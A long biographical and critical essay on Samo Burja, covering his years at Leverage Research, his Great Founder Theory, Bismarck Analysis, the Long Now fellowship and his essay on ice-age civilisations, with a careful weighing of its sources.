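# Samo Burja's career, from Leverage Research to Bismarck Analysis and Palladium Magazine

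## From Slovenia to Leverage Research, up to 2019

Samo Burja is a Slovenian writer on institutions and their founders. According to the Foresight Institute's profile page, *Samo Burja*, he is the founder and president of Bismarck Analysis, a political risk consultancy in San Francisco. He is also editor-in-chief of Palladium, a magazine about governance and society, and was a research fellow at the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit devoted to very long-term thinking. Manifold's *Samo Burja*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, dates the fellowship from 2020 to 2023.

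The public record of Burja's early life is thin. According to the Long Now Foundation's *People of Long Now*, he divides most of his time between California and "his native Slovenia". The rest comes almost entirely from *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, a long article of July 2026 by the journalist Lydia Laurenson about the organisation where Burja worked in his twenties. Laurenson writes that he grew up in the former Yugoslavia, lived through its collapse and wanted to study social stability. If Burja was in his twenties when he joined Leverage in 2015, he was at most six when Slovenia declared independence in June 1991, though the wars elsewhere in the region went on for years. His childhood may well have led him to ask why societies hold together, but Laurenson doesn't quote him saying so.

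His education is even harder to establish. Neither the Long Now profile nor the Manifold notes mention a university or degree. An online encyclopedia entry lists the University of Ljubljana, but its sourcing is weak, and the claim remains unconfirmed without a statement from Burja.

The date of his move to the United States is also uncertain. His earliest confirmed date in California is 2015, when he joined Leverage Research in Oakland, but he may have arrived earlier. The only recorded reason for the move is work, as Leverage gave him a place to pursue research he had already begun. Laurenson adds that foreign members of the group held visas that depended on their Leverage jobs, but does not say whether Burja was one of them.

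### Geoff Anders's plan

Geoff Anders, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers, founded Burja's employer, Leverage Research, in 2011 on a plan that he says goes back to his teens. He would work through philosophy, then psychology, use what he learned about individuals to understand groups and societies, and only then choose interventions and assemble teams to carry them out. In 2024 Anders showed Laurenson a diagram of the plan, about ten boxes joined by lines. The first box is labeled "Answer all philosophical questions" and the last "Improve the world as much as possible". The boxes in between include understanding the structure of society and amassing sufficient resources.

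Anders took this to wealthy technologists. He told Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, that the world's entrenched problems persisted mainly for lack of insight into human behaviour, rather than lack of money, ambition or technology. Tallinn gave $100,000 at the start, and the venture capitalist Peter Thiel later gave several times that. (Thiel and every other funder Laurenson approached declined to comment.) Leverage Research (2023), in a public draft of its history, puts the cost of the project's non-profit organisations at $3.8 million over eight and a half years, with about 45 people at its peak. The for-profit organisations around it paid for themselves.

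The early staff came largely from two overlapping networks, effective altruism and the rationality community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The rationality community grew up around the forum LessWrong and focuses on clear reasoning and the risks of AI. Nevin Freeman, Leverage's fifth employee, had been involved in both. An article led him to LessWrong, which led him to a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, before he met Anders.

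Leverage also contributed to these networks by running two of the first effective altruism conferences, in 2013 and 2014. It later handed the job to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body. Relations then soured over staff and donors. In 2019 Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former head of the Centre who had moved to Leverage, published an apology on Leverage's behalf, conceding that the organisation had acted unilaterally and treated neighbouring organisations as adversaries. She also described Leverage's people as generally more sceptical of mainstream institutions than effective altruists, less reliant on quantitative models, and more focused on group dynamics and power structures. Burja, who wanted to study why institutions fail, would have found more like-minded people at Leverage than at a charity evaluator.

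He would also have found very few constraints on what he studied. Freeman recalls telling recruits that they could work on whatever they wanted if they convinced the group that they were smart, benevolent and driven enough for the responsibility. His examples included ageing, factory farming and the degradation of modern society. Researchers started projects, dropped them and regrouped so often that in 2014 Anders set aside a wall for staff photographs, sorted by team, which people moved as the teams changed.

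The mandate had some limits in practice, most notably on AI. Leverage Research says it set aside artificial general intelligence as too risky during an exploratory phase from January 2011 to June 2014. By contrast, it dropped drugs for raising intelligence because they seemed unlikely to work soon, and sleep optimisation because the benefit looked too small for the difficulty. Laurenson goes further, writing that most members concluded AI research was impossible to pursue safely. By Leverage's dating, the decision was made before Burja arrived, and neither account gives him any part in it. Leverage remained interested in AI after the decision. Freeman's list for recruits included making sure that AI went well for humanity, and trainees in 2015 read an internal summary of "what to take seriously in the AI space".

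### The Sociology department

Burja joined Leverage Research in 2015. According to Laurenson, he had already started work on what he called Great Founder Theory, which concerns how exceptional people extend their reach through organisations. He set up a research group there, which became the department of Sociology.

Leverage Research writes that by May 2015 it had consolidated its efforts around psychology, particularly training people with psychological techniques, and that this remained its major focus until the end. Burja, whose subject was different, arrived that same year, but the organisation's open mandate left room for him. Anders's plan also did, because it called for an understanding of groups and societies once the work on individuals had produced results, and a sociology team could start on that part without waiting.

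Outsiders know little about what the department did day to day. The best short description comes from Hesketh-Rowe, who wrote in 2019 that Leverage's work in sociology covered group dynamics, past civilisations and institutions. Leverage and Burja also share the term "social technologies". In its 2023 history, Leverage uses it for such things as consensus practices, which it had explored before mid-2014. It later became one of Burja's own terms, meaning a designed and teachable way of coordinating people. Leverage wrote that history long after Burja had influenced the organisation, so either could have borrowed the term from the other.

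Very little of the research reached the public at the time. From April 2012 to June 2019, Leverage worked under information-management policies that it says were meant to prevent misuse of its results and protect people's privacy. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous 2021 LessWrong post, describes the restrictions more harshly. It says that members signed an agreement not to publish almost anything, and that one was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. A LessWrong moderator vouched for the poster as a user in good standing, which gives the post some credibility but doesn't verify its claims. According to Hesketh-Rowe, some findings seemed dangerous to share, but often the researchers preferred to move on to the next question rather than write up the last one.

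Leverage also kept poor records. It concedes that it had no official system for reporting research, so some work never entered any institutional record, and that it later had to piece together a single report on argument mapping from interviews, memories and more than forty documents. In 2023 much of its social science was still unpublished, which makes it hard to compare Burja's later writings with what his department produced. It is unclear how much of Great Founder Theory came from him alone and how much came from colleagues whose notes nobody outside Leverage has seen.

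Burja had high standing within Leverage. Laurenson names him as one of four people who held the title of "master". The others were a visiting teacher of bodywork (a hands-on practice that Leverage adopted for psychological research), a man who had developed his own school of meditation, and Anders. The word had a commercial background, since Silicon Valley investors prize talent. In 2017, while raising money for Leverage's for-profit training company, Anders promised Thiel that within three years the group would find or create ten "masters" who excelled at a discipline. Laurenson does not explain how anyone earned the title, and calls its status unclear but powerful. A former member told Laurenson that those who held it had a "halo" that left colleagues with a blind spot about character and ethics. The title is decent evidence that people at Leverage regarded Burja as exceptional, but it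 is not evidence of the quality of his research, which hardly anyone outside the group could read.

### Neoreaction

Laurenson also reports that Burja was already involved with neoreaction when he arrived. Neoreaction is an online right-wing current, critical of democracy, that overlapped with parts of the technology world in the 2010s. Justin Tomczyk (2026) places its origins on the fringes of Silicon Valley and links it with a "Dark Enlightenment". It had some connections to the rationality community, so someone with such interests might have come across Leverage that way, although Laurenson does not say that Burja did.

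The article presents Burja as an example of Leverage's pluralism, its habit of treating a recruit's unusual framework as a plus. More neoreactionaries joined over the years, and some clashed with feminist colleagues. Two of them, Wolf Tivy and Jonah Bennett, co-founded Palladium while working at Leverage.

Laurenson cites no source for the statement about Burja, quotes no reply from him on it, and doesn't specify whether "involved" meant writing, organising, or reading and arguing with friends. Laurenson knows the milieu at first hand and discloses a past personal tie to Curtis Yarvin, the movement's best-known writer, which adds to that knowledge but could also bias the account. Burja's own description of his politics in 2015 would be better evidence than any outside label, but none has been found.

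The label's meaning has also shifted since then. The philosopher Yuk Hui (2025) recalls in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* that the ideology was still largely underground as late as 2017, spreading on 4chan and Reddit and among small groups of intellectuals. On Hui's reading, it entered the White House only after the American election of November 2024, through Vice President J. D. Vance and his ties to Yarvin and Thiel. People involved in 2015 were taking part in an obscure internet subculture, but readers now will tend to associate the label with something much larger.

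### The end of Leverage 1.0

On 30 June 2019 Anders called a meeting in the group's building on Lake Merritt, told everyone that the ecosystem "had ceased to fulfill its function", and began taking the photographs down from the wall. That year Hesketh-Rowe introduced the name "Leverage 1.0" for the defunct ecosystem of Leverage Research and the organisations that had grown up around it since 2011. A smaller institute kept the name Leverage Research and turned to the early history of the sciences. Most of the staff left. According to Leverage, they had a month's notice and, in some cases, a little bridge funding.

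In 2019 Hesketh-Rowe presented the break-up as a management problem, saying that autonomous teams had developed their own plans and cultures and that the organization needed central direction, but many researchers had joined precisely because it had none. Leverage Research repeated this explanation in 2023 but also cited what it now calls intention research, which its psychology researchers had begun in 2018. This work deepened the divisions between teams and seemed to be having bad effects on some of the people doing it.

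This work belonged to the Psychology programme, not to Burja's department. Psychology had grown out of Anders's theory of belief and action and a technique called charting, in which a person draws boxes and arrows to trace the beliefs behind a behaviour. The programme added bodywork in 2017. By late 2018 some members thought they could sense harmful mental "objects" and pass them to one another, and a few used the word "demons". The anonymous post of 2021 describes experiments on the "sociology" of the group, where the word refers to the members' own dynamics and not to the department that studied institutions. Burja's researchers still worked in this atmosphere, because many members shared a building and nearly everyone at Leverage, whatever their specialty, practised the introspective techniques.

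The wider public learned of it from Zoe Curzi, who had taken part in the psychology research from 2017. In *My Experience with Leverage Research*, which the EA Forum dates to 13 October 2021, Curzi described months of fear of mental invasion and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Leverage held an inquiry and reported in April 2022 that members' experiences had generally been positive, but that three to five of the roughly 45 members had had very negative ones. Leverage accepts that Curzi's bad experiences were genuine but disputes much of the rest of the account. Several former members, including two who gave evidence to the inquiry, told Laurenson that they were bitterly disappointed by the inquiry. Because Leverage was investigating itself, the estimate of three to five is better read as a minimum.

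Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and once interned at Leverage, called Laurenson's own article mediocre. He thought nearly all of it literally true and recommended it to people looking for facts, but not as an overview. He said that Leverage had used spies in other organisations and tried to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that the article omitted both. He also said that several people had clearly suffered psychotic breaks, whereas Laurenson found little evidence of any. Leverage accuses Habryka of attacking its reputation during a dispute over funding in 2021.

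Laurenson also has personal ties to the story. One of the main sources is a close friend of Laurenson's, and a coaching programme run by former members has featured Laurenson as a creator. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had earlier funded Leverage itself, partly funded the article. However, *New York Magazine* originally commissioned the story, and two professional fact-checkers and a legal reviewer went through it before Laurenson published it independently. The most important objections concern emphasis and omission, so the plain facts about Burja, such as the year he joined and the department he started, remain fairly reliable. The remark about neoreaction is less reliable because it is unsourced.

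After June 2019, many of Leverage's teams continued as independent organisations. Bismarck Analysis became the outlet for Burja's research. The Long Now Foundation profile describes the firm as drawing on "foundational sociological research" that he and his team had conducted over the previous decade. The profile does not mention Leverage, but the decade before his 2020 to 2023 fellowship covers all his years there, and the Sociology department is the obvious candidate for at least part of that team.

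## Great Founder Theory, published from 2018

Great Founder Theory is Burja's thesis that a few exceptional people shape history through the institutions they build. He worked on it in Leverage's Sociology department. Version 1.43 of the book, *Great Founder Theory* (Burja, 2018), is dated August 2018, ten months before Leverage dropped the policies that kept most of its research private. The draft groups about ninety pages of essays under three headings: key concepts, core theory and supplementary documents. The title essay takes up six pages, while "Empire Theory", a chapter on competition and power, takes up 26.

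Burja posted the title essay on LessWrong on 5 September 2018, and he also published other chapters there one by one. Much of the available criticism of the theory is in the comments on those posts. In 2020 he released a revised manuscript as a free PDF on his website.

Burja kept the thesis and its main vocabulary in the revision. The clearest change in how he presented the theory is that he gave more weight to knowledge. Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja*, an interview from July 2020, covers "intellectual dark matter" at some length, while the 2018 draft has no chapter on it. The phrase refers to knowledge that outsiders can't see but can infer, because an institution could not work without it. One of his examples is the unpublished detail of how a company makes a microchip.

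### The argument

The 2018 draft opens with Barack Obama's election, which some journalists credited to the candidate, others to George W. Bush's unpopularity, and others to a cultural shift. Burja takes each explanation as a sign of the journalist's "theory of history", or idea of how things generally happen. He thinks everyone acts on such a theory, usually without noticing, and that people with a wrong one will misjudge what their own efforts can do. He writes that nobody has the true theory yet, because anyone who did would be visibly powerful.

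A complete account of historical causes would be too complicated to use, so Burja assumes that a few factors have disproportionately large effects and looks for those. This assumption already favors explanations that center on a few people.

Burja next defines an institution. Jim Rutt, a podcaster and former technology executive, asked him to do so on The Jim Rutt Show on 23 March 2021, and he answered roughly that an institution is a zone of close coordination maintained by automated systems (*Transcript of Episode 117*). By automation he means procedures that break a task into steps so small that nobody involved has to understand the whole, as on an assembly line, yet the result is still reliable. Bureaucracies are the most automated kind of institution. He is more interested in institutions that correct themselves, such as a religion whose members at every level believe in its mission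 and keep remaking it.

Burja calls the procedures, laws and rituals themselves social technologies. Politeness is a small one, which he compares to a communications protocol. He prefers the term to "culture" because people can take a technology out of the society that invented it and use it elsewhere. Japan took up capitalism without converting to Protestantism, although a famous theory had made Protestantism a necessary step. (Burja credited that theory to Émile Durkheim, but it is usually associated with Max Weber.)

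In *Functional Institutions are the Exception*, Burja argues that most institutions are not functional, meaning that they don't achieve their purpose. He told LessWrong readers that this essay was the seed of the whole draft. He argues that within any type of institution, some organisations outperform others by orders of magnitude. In his view, most of the institutions we see work well enough to have survived, but only because worse ones have disappeared, so their survival is no evidence that people are good at building institutions.

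Other organisations copy successful ones, but tend to copy their outward forms without the understanding behind them. Burja thinks copying loses so much that complicated social technologies cannot build up through small improvements passed from group to group, so somebody has to design them more or less whole.

Even a well-designed institution decays. Its procedures have to change with circumstances, but the people who knew what the procedures were for retire or die. Staff also prefer to report good news. In the Palladium interview, Burja pictures a control room where every panel shows a green light because the lights are broken. He thinks repair is possible but much harder than starting again.

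Burja therefore attributes large changes in society to founders. If new social technologies are scarce and don't accumulate by themselves, a big change has to wait until an individual or small group invents one and builds an institution around it. His example is Joseph Smith, who began at the fringes of American society and created a new centre around himself by founding Mormonism. But the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because functional institutions could be rare, hard to copy and prone to decay, and still come from committees, rival factions or luck.

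### Players, power and knowledge

Burja uses three pairs of terms to describe who can build or repair an institution. One pair is live and dead players. A live player is a person or tightly coordinated group able to do things it has not done before, while a dead player works from a script. In July 2020, Burja cited the pandemic as a test and said very few institutions had adapted to it with any agility. He said live players might work inside the institutions that had not adapted, but not in positions where they could direct them.

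Burja distinguishes owned power, which other people cannot easily take away, from borrowed power, which they can. A bureaucrat's authority is borrowed, since whoever runs the bureaucracy can withdraw it. A founder who built the organisation and understands how it works usually owns the power to reshape it, but its official head may not. Burja suggests that a chief executive who didn't found the company, and doesn't know why its procedures exist, may effectively be a bureaucrat despite the title.

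A tradition of knowledge is a body of knowledge that successive generations have worked on. Burja calls a tradition living if people who understand it have passed that understanding on, and gives cryptography as an example. A living tradition can still teach things that are false. In a dead tradition only the outward forms survive, as with scholars who can recite Aristotle but can't argue as he did, or monks who chant the instructions for meditation instead of meditating. He adds a third category, lost traditions, such as the theology of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect whose beliefs survive only in the words of its critics.

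Traditions often die unnoticed because students can show what Burja calls counterfeit understanding. They repeat the teacher's statements, pass the tests and teach others to do the same. A craftsman who writes down how to carve a wooden horse may record every motion but leave out how hard to press the tool. An institution can also disguise a lost ability as a change of purpose. Burja imagines a country that has forgotten how to make swords and insists that modern combat favours spears.

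Burja thinks the best sign of a living tradition is a chain of masters and apprentices whose work shows shared methods. This is sensible advice, but it is difficult to apply from outside the field. Burja himself mistakenly names Gilles Deleuze, rather than Jacques Derrida, as a founder of deconstruction in a passage arguing that today's professors no longer understand it.

### The succession problem

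Burja compares the leader of a working institution to a pilot. When a founder leaves, the successor needs both the power to steer and the skill to do it well. If both pass to the successor, the institution can keep adapting. A successor with the power but not the skill can give orders, but will either repeat what was done before or change things without knowing what they were for. One with the skill but not the power may see what needs repair, but rivals block the repair or the successor goes elsewhere. If neither passes on, the institution keeps following its existing procedures until circumstances change too much for them to work.

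Each change of leader therefore has to pass on both power and skill, and this has to succeed every generation. If, for illustration, power and skill each passed intact seven times in ten, independently of each other, both would pass about half the time. Only about one institution in seventeen would then get through four changes of leader without losing any power or skill. Burja gives no such figures, but they help explain why he expects decay even where each generation does a fairly good job.

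The two requirements also conflict. An open contest can identify the most skilled candidate, but it gives the losers a reason to fight the result. Inheritance settles who is in charge but doesn't ensure that the heir is skilled.

Burja describes how Kongō Gumi, an Osaka builder that dates its founding to 578, passed on both skill and power through *mukoyōshi*, the Japanese custom of adopting a son-in-law into the family. The man learned the skill as an apprentice and gained power through adoption and eventual ownership of the firm. The family could also look beyond its own sons for someone able to run the firm, without opening the succession to every outsider.

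Burja presents the firm as family-owned and still in business, but the family lost control in 2006, when the debt-laden company became part of a larger construction group. Fourteen centuries is still an extraordinarily long time, and debt can ruin a company that has a good heir. But one exceptionally old firm can't show how often adopting sons-in-law works, because firms that did so and failed don't become famous.

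He has since extended the argument to other family firms. In the podcast episode *Are Dynasties Better Than Meritocracies*, Burja and Torenberg argue that inheritance can often solve succession better than selection on merit. The companies they discuss, the *New York Times*, Samsung and the Wallenberg companies in Sweden, are also famous firms that have survived.

Botswana's first change of president closely fits Burja's model, and he wrote an essay about the country, *What Botswana Can Teach Us About Political Stability*. Seretse Khama, the heir to a major Tswana chieftaincy, led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980. His successor, Quett Masire, had helped him found the ruling party and had been his vice-president throughout, so Masire had both authority and experience. Later presidents had also served as vice-president first.

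In 2024 voters removed that party after 58 years, and it gave up power peacefully. This is good evidence that the institutions no longer depended on the people who built them, but weaker evidence that Khama explains their success. Botswana also had diamonds, and Tswana chiefs had consulted their people in public assemblies long before Khama was born. One country's history isn't enough to separate the founder's contribution from these factors.

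### Objections and replies

LessWrong readers soon told Burja that he had reinvented "great man" history, the nineteenth-century approach associated with Thomas Carlyle. That approach has a poor reputation, and *Gap Week* (2026), a post on a history blog, tentatively promises to refute it thoroughly someday. Burja replied at the time only that he had discussed the great man theory in earlier essays.

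He gave a fuller answer to Palladium in 2020. He said that great man history focuses on participation in grand events, such as a general's victory, whereas he would look at the general's military reforms. He granted that Napoleon's skill in battle was extremely important, but said his lasting contribution was national conscription, a style of delegated command that influenced the Prussians, and a legal code that many places kept after his armies had left. This is a real difference, because historians can trace such things after the great man is dead. Burja then added Napoleon's myth, because later statesmen imitated it, and said that being an archetype gave Napoleon a founder-like role. If a reputation can count, it is harder to distinguish a founder from a famous man.

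Some readers asked about people, such as the Buddha, who changed the world without building much. Defenders of the theory can credit the monks who organised his followers, as they can credit Paul for the Christian church, but one commenter pointed out that both the teacher and the organiser may have been indispensable. Another reader contrasted the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which plainly owed a lot to Admiral Hyman Rickover, with Bell Labs, where the case for a strong founder is much more doubtful. Burja does not seem to have answered either point.

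Burja has responded to the criticism that he neglects structural causes and chance. He told Palladium that he is in a way a determinist, and he accepts that society forms its founders. But he argues that nobody can work out in advance which creative individual a society will produce or what that person will know, so he takes founders as given and studies what they do and how hard it is for them to do it. He also accepts that they work with the materials around them and can achieve only so much in a lifetime. This is a reasonable way to set up a research programme, but it doesn't refute structural explanations, because an event can be unpredictable in its details and still very likely to happen in some form. One LessWrong commenter, though sympathetic to the view that individuals matter, thought we would probably have relativity by now even without Einstein.

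Rutt also argued that institutions evolve as well as being designed. In the early 1980s he had redesigned the bulletin board of The Source, an early consumer online service, and he could trace a line from it to Facebook through many small changes by competing companies, some of which failed. Burja replied that such competition is typical of golden ages, and that societies such as Bronze Age Egypt went for very long periods with little change. He argued that people are conformist, which leaves little variation for selection to work on, so a society can be badly adapted to its circumstances long before evolution corrects this. He also pointed to new religions that had transformed societies within about twenty years, which he considers too fast for an evolutionary explanation.

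His reply works better for stagnant societies than for the modern world. If competition produces a lot of innovation in dynamic periods, then founders matter least, relative to other factors, in the periods that supply many of his examples. Burja believes that stagnant societies could always have jumped to a different state, but no historical record could confirm this.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. In the comments on *The Succession Problem*, one reader asked for any example of a successful succession, another wanted real handovers chosen without cherry-picking, and a third noted that the essay had no examples. One commenter also objected that many small groups, such as church congregations, run on shared beliefs rather than a powerful leader, and that growth kills more companies than succession does. In the same thread, Burja wrote that today's government agencies and corporations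 are old and need renewal, and blamed a widespread failure of succession. He gave no cases there, and his remark did not address the point about congregations.

Burja knows how survivorship distorts the record. In *Why do civilizations collapse?*, a 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that no complete work survives for 94% of the Greek and Roman authors we know by name. When Palladium's audience asked whether a society could train great founders from childhood, he warned that we don't necessarily see the attempts that failed. The same warning applies to founders. We remember the prophet whose religion spread and mostly forget others who may have been as gifted and determined. Without them for comparison, we cannot tell how much of a founder's success came from ability.

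It is also unclear what would disprove the theory. A LessWrong reader applied Burja's account of bureaucracies to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933 to develop a poor region. The reader concluded that it didn't fit, because the agency had taken on many unrelated tasks from early on and had outlived both its creator and its original purpose. Another reader replied that this was exactly what Burja would expect of an abandoned bureaucracy. English common law, which judges built up case by case over centuries, seems to be a functional institution without a founder, but a defender of the theory could name Henry II as its founder. Burja could reduce the problem by saying in advance who counts as a founder and how long after their departure an institution should start to fail.

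One reader of *Functional Institutions are the Exception* agreed with much of it but complained that it made bold claims in rapid succession and supported them mainly with anecdotes and simple models. Burja conceded that the essay was compressed and relied on his other writing, but he defended its style. He argued that academic writing has gone too far in displaying intelligence and diligence, both of which are easy to fake, and that the best argument resembles the simplest valid proof.

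His defence fails because it compares the theory to a proof. A reader can check a proof on the page, but whether some organisations outperform others by orders of magnitude depends on facts about organisations. His evidence for the theory consists of historical cases, many of them a sentence or two long, rather than statistical tests. The numbers he uses are often estimates made in conversation. For example, he suggested that if nobody in Silicon Valley believed in founders, about 80% of its companies would still exist, but not the most interesting 20%. He has not published a proper test, which would take every institution of one kind from one period, including those that failed, and compare how they fared after their founders left.

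## Bismarck Analysis and the Long Now fellowship

Burja was already running Bismarck Analysis when Leverage 1.0 ended. A Palladium podcast from about May 2019, some weeks before Anders called the closing meeting, introduces him as the firm's founder. The year he founded it and the names of his first colleagues are unconfirmed. In The New Modality's *Tiny Interview*, Burja credits the firm's research to "my team and I" without naming its members, so it is unclear how many people from the Sociology department followed him.

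In an interview, From the New World's *Samo Burja Transcript*, Burja explains that he named Bismarck Analysis after Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor of unified Germany, because he greatly admires him. Bismarck was a monarchist and a traditionalist, yet he introduced one of the first state retirement systems because he saw that industrialisation had changed what it took to prevent revolution. Burja admires this willingness to deal with conditions as they are. He also thinks Germany's foreign policy was never better than under Bismarck, and that Bismarck would have faced up to Europe's dependence on Russian energy.

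Some of this praise is too generous. Burja seems to count the modern research university among the things we inherit from Bismarck, but the University of Berlin, usually considered its model, opened in 1810, five years before Bismarck was born. Bismarck is also an odd choice for someone so concerned with succession. His authority was what Burja would call borrowed, because it came from the king. In 1890 a new emperor, Wilhelm II, forced him out and let his treaty with Russia lapse.

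### What the firm sells

Political risk consultants usually tell companies how elections, wars or new regulations could affect their investments. Within this field, Bismarck specialises in institutional analysis for clients in North America and Europe, according to Foresight Institute's *Senior Fellow Samo Burja*. For example, a company might want to know who in a ministry can really change a policy, or a donor might want to know whether an agency can spend a grant well.

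The description of Bismarck has changed over time. Palladium's *Civilization Before History* (2026), which announces a lecture by Burja, calls it a research firm that also does strategic consulting for "industry leaders, philanthropists, and governments", and doesn't mention political risk. The firm may have changed its business or only its wording.

None of these descriptions names a client, and the firm's revenue is not public. Burja's speaking engagements give some idea of the circles he moves in. The Long Now Foundation says he has spoken at the World Economic Forum at Davos and at YC 120, a conference run by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

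### How Burja judges an institution

Burja has said more about his criteria than about how his analysts gather evidence. He told From the New World that institutions don't have to be transparent about how they work, even to their own members, who may be wrong about why their organisation succeeds. An analyst who accepts the mission statement, or only interviews the staff, could therefore miss the institution's real function, which Burja says takes a very close investigation to find.

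Burja looks first at an institution's performance because he expects a functional one to do far better than its competitors. Most of the others seem to him like "bad Xerox copies".

Burja then distinguishes several kinds of decay. One is obsolescence, when nobody knows what an old institution should do in new circumstances. His examples are Yahoo in 2010 and the British monarchy. He thinks people blame obsolescence too readily on new technology, since they often haven't understood what the institution was for. An institution can also rot, when its working parts waste away, or ossify, because every new procedure soon has people who benefit from keeping it. As a result, a department is much easier to create than to close.

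The distinction matters to a client because each problem needs a different remedy. New leaders who are free to make changes might rescue an agency that had become rigid, but would do little for one that had lost its skills.

Burja's account of NASA shows how he moves from facts to a judgement. He says the NASA that went to the Moon is best understood as a Second World War project run after the war. Many of its people had served in the war effort and knew from experience how a very large bureaucracy worked. American corporations of the 1950s resembled the military for the same reason. On this reading, NASA's ability came from one generation's wartime experience, so the agency could lose that ability as the generation retired, even if it kept its buildings and procedures.

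This is plausible, but funding is an obvious alternative explanation. NASA received about 4% of federal spending in the mid-1960s and about 1% a decade later. To separate the two causes, an analyst would have to compare NASA with agencies that had similar veterans but less money, or with lavishly funded projects run by younger people. Burja makes neither comparison in the interview, where he mentions NASA only in passing. A client paying for a full study should expect such a comparison.

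### The Bismarck Brief

The firm's regular publication is the *Bismarck Brief*, a Substack newsletter. Paying subscribers get a weekly study of an industry, an organisation or a live player, and can suggest subjects. Free subscribers get an occasional short report. Sidestack's *Bismarck Brief*, an undated directory entry, lists the price as $1,060 a year or $120 a month. Annual subscribers therefore pay about $20 a study, which is a high price for a newsletter but a very low one for consulting.

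Sidestack lists more than 100 paying subscribers and more than 24,000 free ones. At the annual price, 100 subscribers would bring in $106,000 a year before fees and discounts. Actual revenue could be several times higher, since "more than 100" is only a minimum. The free list may be worth more to the firm as advertising for its consulting.

The launch date is uncertain. Reletter's *Bismarck Brief*, another directory entry, lists 246 issues and a weekly schedule. If the firm never published more than one issue a week, it must have started publishing by about March 2022, though extra free reports would allow a somewhat later start. Both directories list only Burja as the author, but he probably has help with the research and writing, because a weekly study would be a lot of work for someone who also runs the company.

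There is no public scorecard of the firm's forecasts, so outsiders can't say how accurate they are. One of Burja's own forecasts is trivial but easy to check. He guaranteed the host of From the New World that within five or ten years journalists would be calling people "the Elon Musk of" something. The host replied that he thought *The New York Times* had done it in the past week.

### The Long Now Foundation

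Burja's fellowship let him think about a much longer period than most consulting clients would pay for. The Long Now Foundation works from Fort Mason in San Francisco and had a core staff of ten when the consultancy Roland Berger profiled it in *The futurists changing the way we look at time*. Paul Saffo, a forecaster on its board, said in the profile that the foundation regards anything under 10,000 years as short-termism. Its best-known project is a clock that its engineers intend to run for that long. The foundation also writes years with five digits, such as 02010.

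Manifold says that Burja studied "how institutions can endure for centuries and millennia" at Long Now and that his fellowship ended in 2023, but the notes to an April 2024 episode of Razib Khan's podcast, Unsupervised Learning, still call him a Long Now research fellow. The most likely explanation is that someone reused an old biography. Burja has also been a senior research fellow in political science at the Foresight Institute, an emerging-technology non-profit. Consilience Project's *About the Project* lists him under "Geopolitical Intelligence".

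His research question extends the succession problem to far longer periods. If an institution changes leaders every 25 years and each change has a 99% chance of success, it has a 67% chance of getting through 1,000 years without a failure. Over the foundation's 10,000 years, the chance falls below 2%. An institution therefore has to be able to recover from bad successions to last that long.

Burja points out that social technologies can last a thousand years or more, citing the continuity between Roman codes of law and modern civil law in continental Europe. This doesn't quite answer the question about institutions, because the law outlasted the courts and officials who had applied it. The Western Roman state collapsed, and medieval scholars took up its law again centuries later from surviving texts.

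The White Horse of Uffington is a closer fit. It is a huge figure on an English hillside, made of chalk lines cut through the turf. A book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in Scene Wiki's *Stonehenge*, says that the horse would disappear after twenty years of neglect, yet local people have kept it visible for 3,000 years. The reviewer thinks all human institutions need the same kind of upkeep. But scouring a chalk horse is unusually easy to pass on, because the work is simple and anyone in the valley can see when it needs doing. Nobody can tell just by looking when a university or a central bank needs upkeep.

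### The argument over ice age civilisations

In May 2021, after a trip to Turkey, Burja made his most disputed claim of these years. *Why Civilization Is Older Than We Thought* (Burja, 2021) argued that complex societies may be tens of thousands of years older than historians believe.

He began with Göbekli Tepe, a site in south-eastern Turkey where people put up stone buildings about 11,500 years ago. Some of its T-shaped pillars are 18 feet tall and weigh ten to twenty tons each. Archaeologists have estimated that quarrying and moving them took about five hundred people. The site is about four thousand years older than the first Sumerian cities, and older than the generally accepted date for farming. In the usual account, farming came first. It produced a surplus of grain, which people had to store and defend, and later they needed governments to organise irrigation.

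Burja offered the Calusa of Florida as evidence that a complex society doesn't need farming. They had a hierarchical society, built mounds and wide canals, and lived mainly on fish, which they stored in enclosures called watercourts. Ice age hunters could also have had plenty of food, because mammoths and other large animals were abundant. In Russia, archaeologists have found a large circular structure, more than 25,000 years old, built from the remains of up to sixty mammoths. Burja reasoned that if fishing or hunting can support a complex society, then a lack of social technology held civilisation back, and such societies could have existed during the ice age.

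Burja went further and suggested that large societies are part of our "extended phenotype", a biologist's term for the things an animal reliably makes, such as a beaver's dam. Modern humans have smaller teeth and slighter skeletons than Neanderthals, much as domestic animals do compared with wild ones. He took this as a sign that we evolved in societies of tens or even hundreds of thousands. The anatomy might show that evolution favoured docile people, but it doesn't show how many of them lived together. His other very old evidence, stone tools on Crete that are at least 130,000 years old, suggests that early humans crossed the sea, but a small band could have done that.

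In the essay, Burja surprisingly concludes that the builders of Göbekli Tepe probably did farm or keep herds, because the lakes nearby held too few fish, the land was too dry for large herds of game, and the site had yielded only a few animal remains. The last point is wrong. Excavators have recovered tens of thousands of animal bones there, many from gazelle and other wild game, so hunting remains a good explanation of how the builders ate. This supports his general claim that complex societies can do without farming, but it undermines his suggestion that farming is thousands of years older than the evidence shows.

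The essay is stronger on archaeology as an institution, where Burja reasons much as he does about organisations. He notes that a survey team visited Göbekli Tepe in 1963 and mistook the tops of its pillars for medieval tombstones. Klaus Schmidt recognised what they were in the 1990s because he had already dug at a similar, younger site. Twenty years later, by Schmidt's estimate, archaeologists had excavated only 5% of Göbekli Tepe. The German Archaeological Institute, which employed Schmidt for much of his career, has a yearly budget of €38 million. Governments also decide who may dig. Burja expected Turkey's government to stay friendly to archaeologists for a decade or two, since a nationalist government gains prestige from presenting the country as the birthplace of civilisation. He concluded from this that major finds were still to come and that Turkey was a good place to look.

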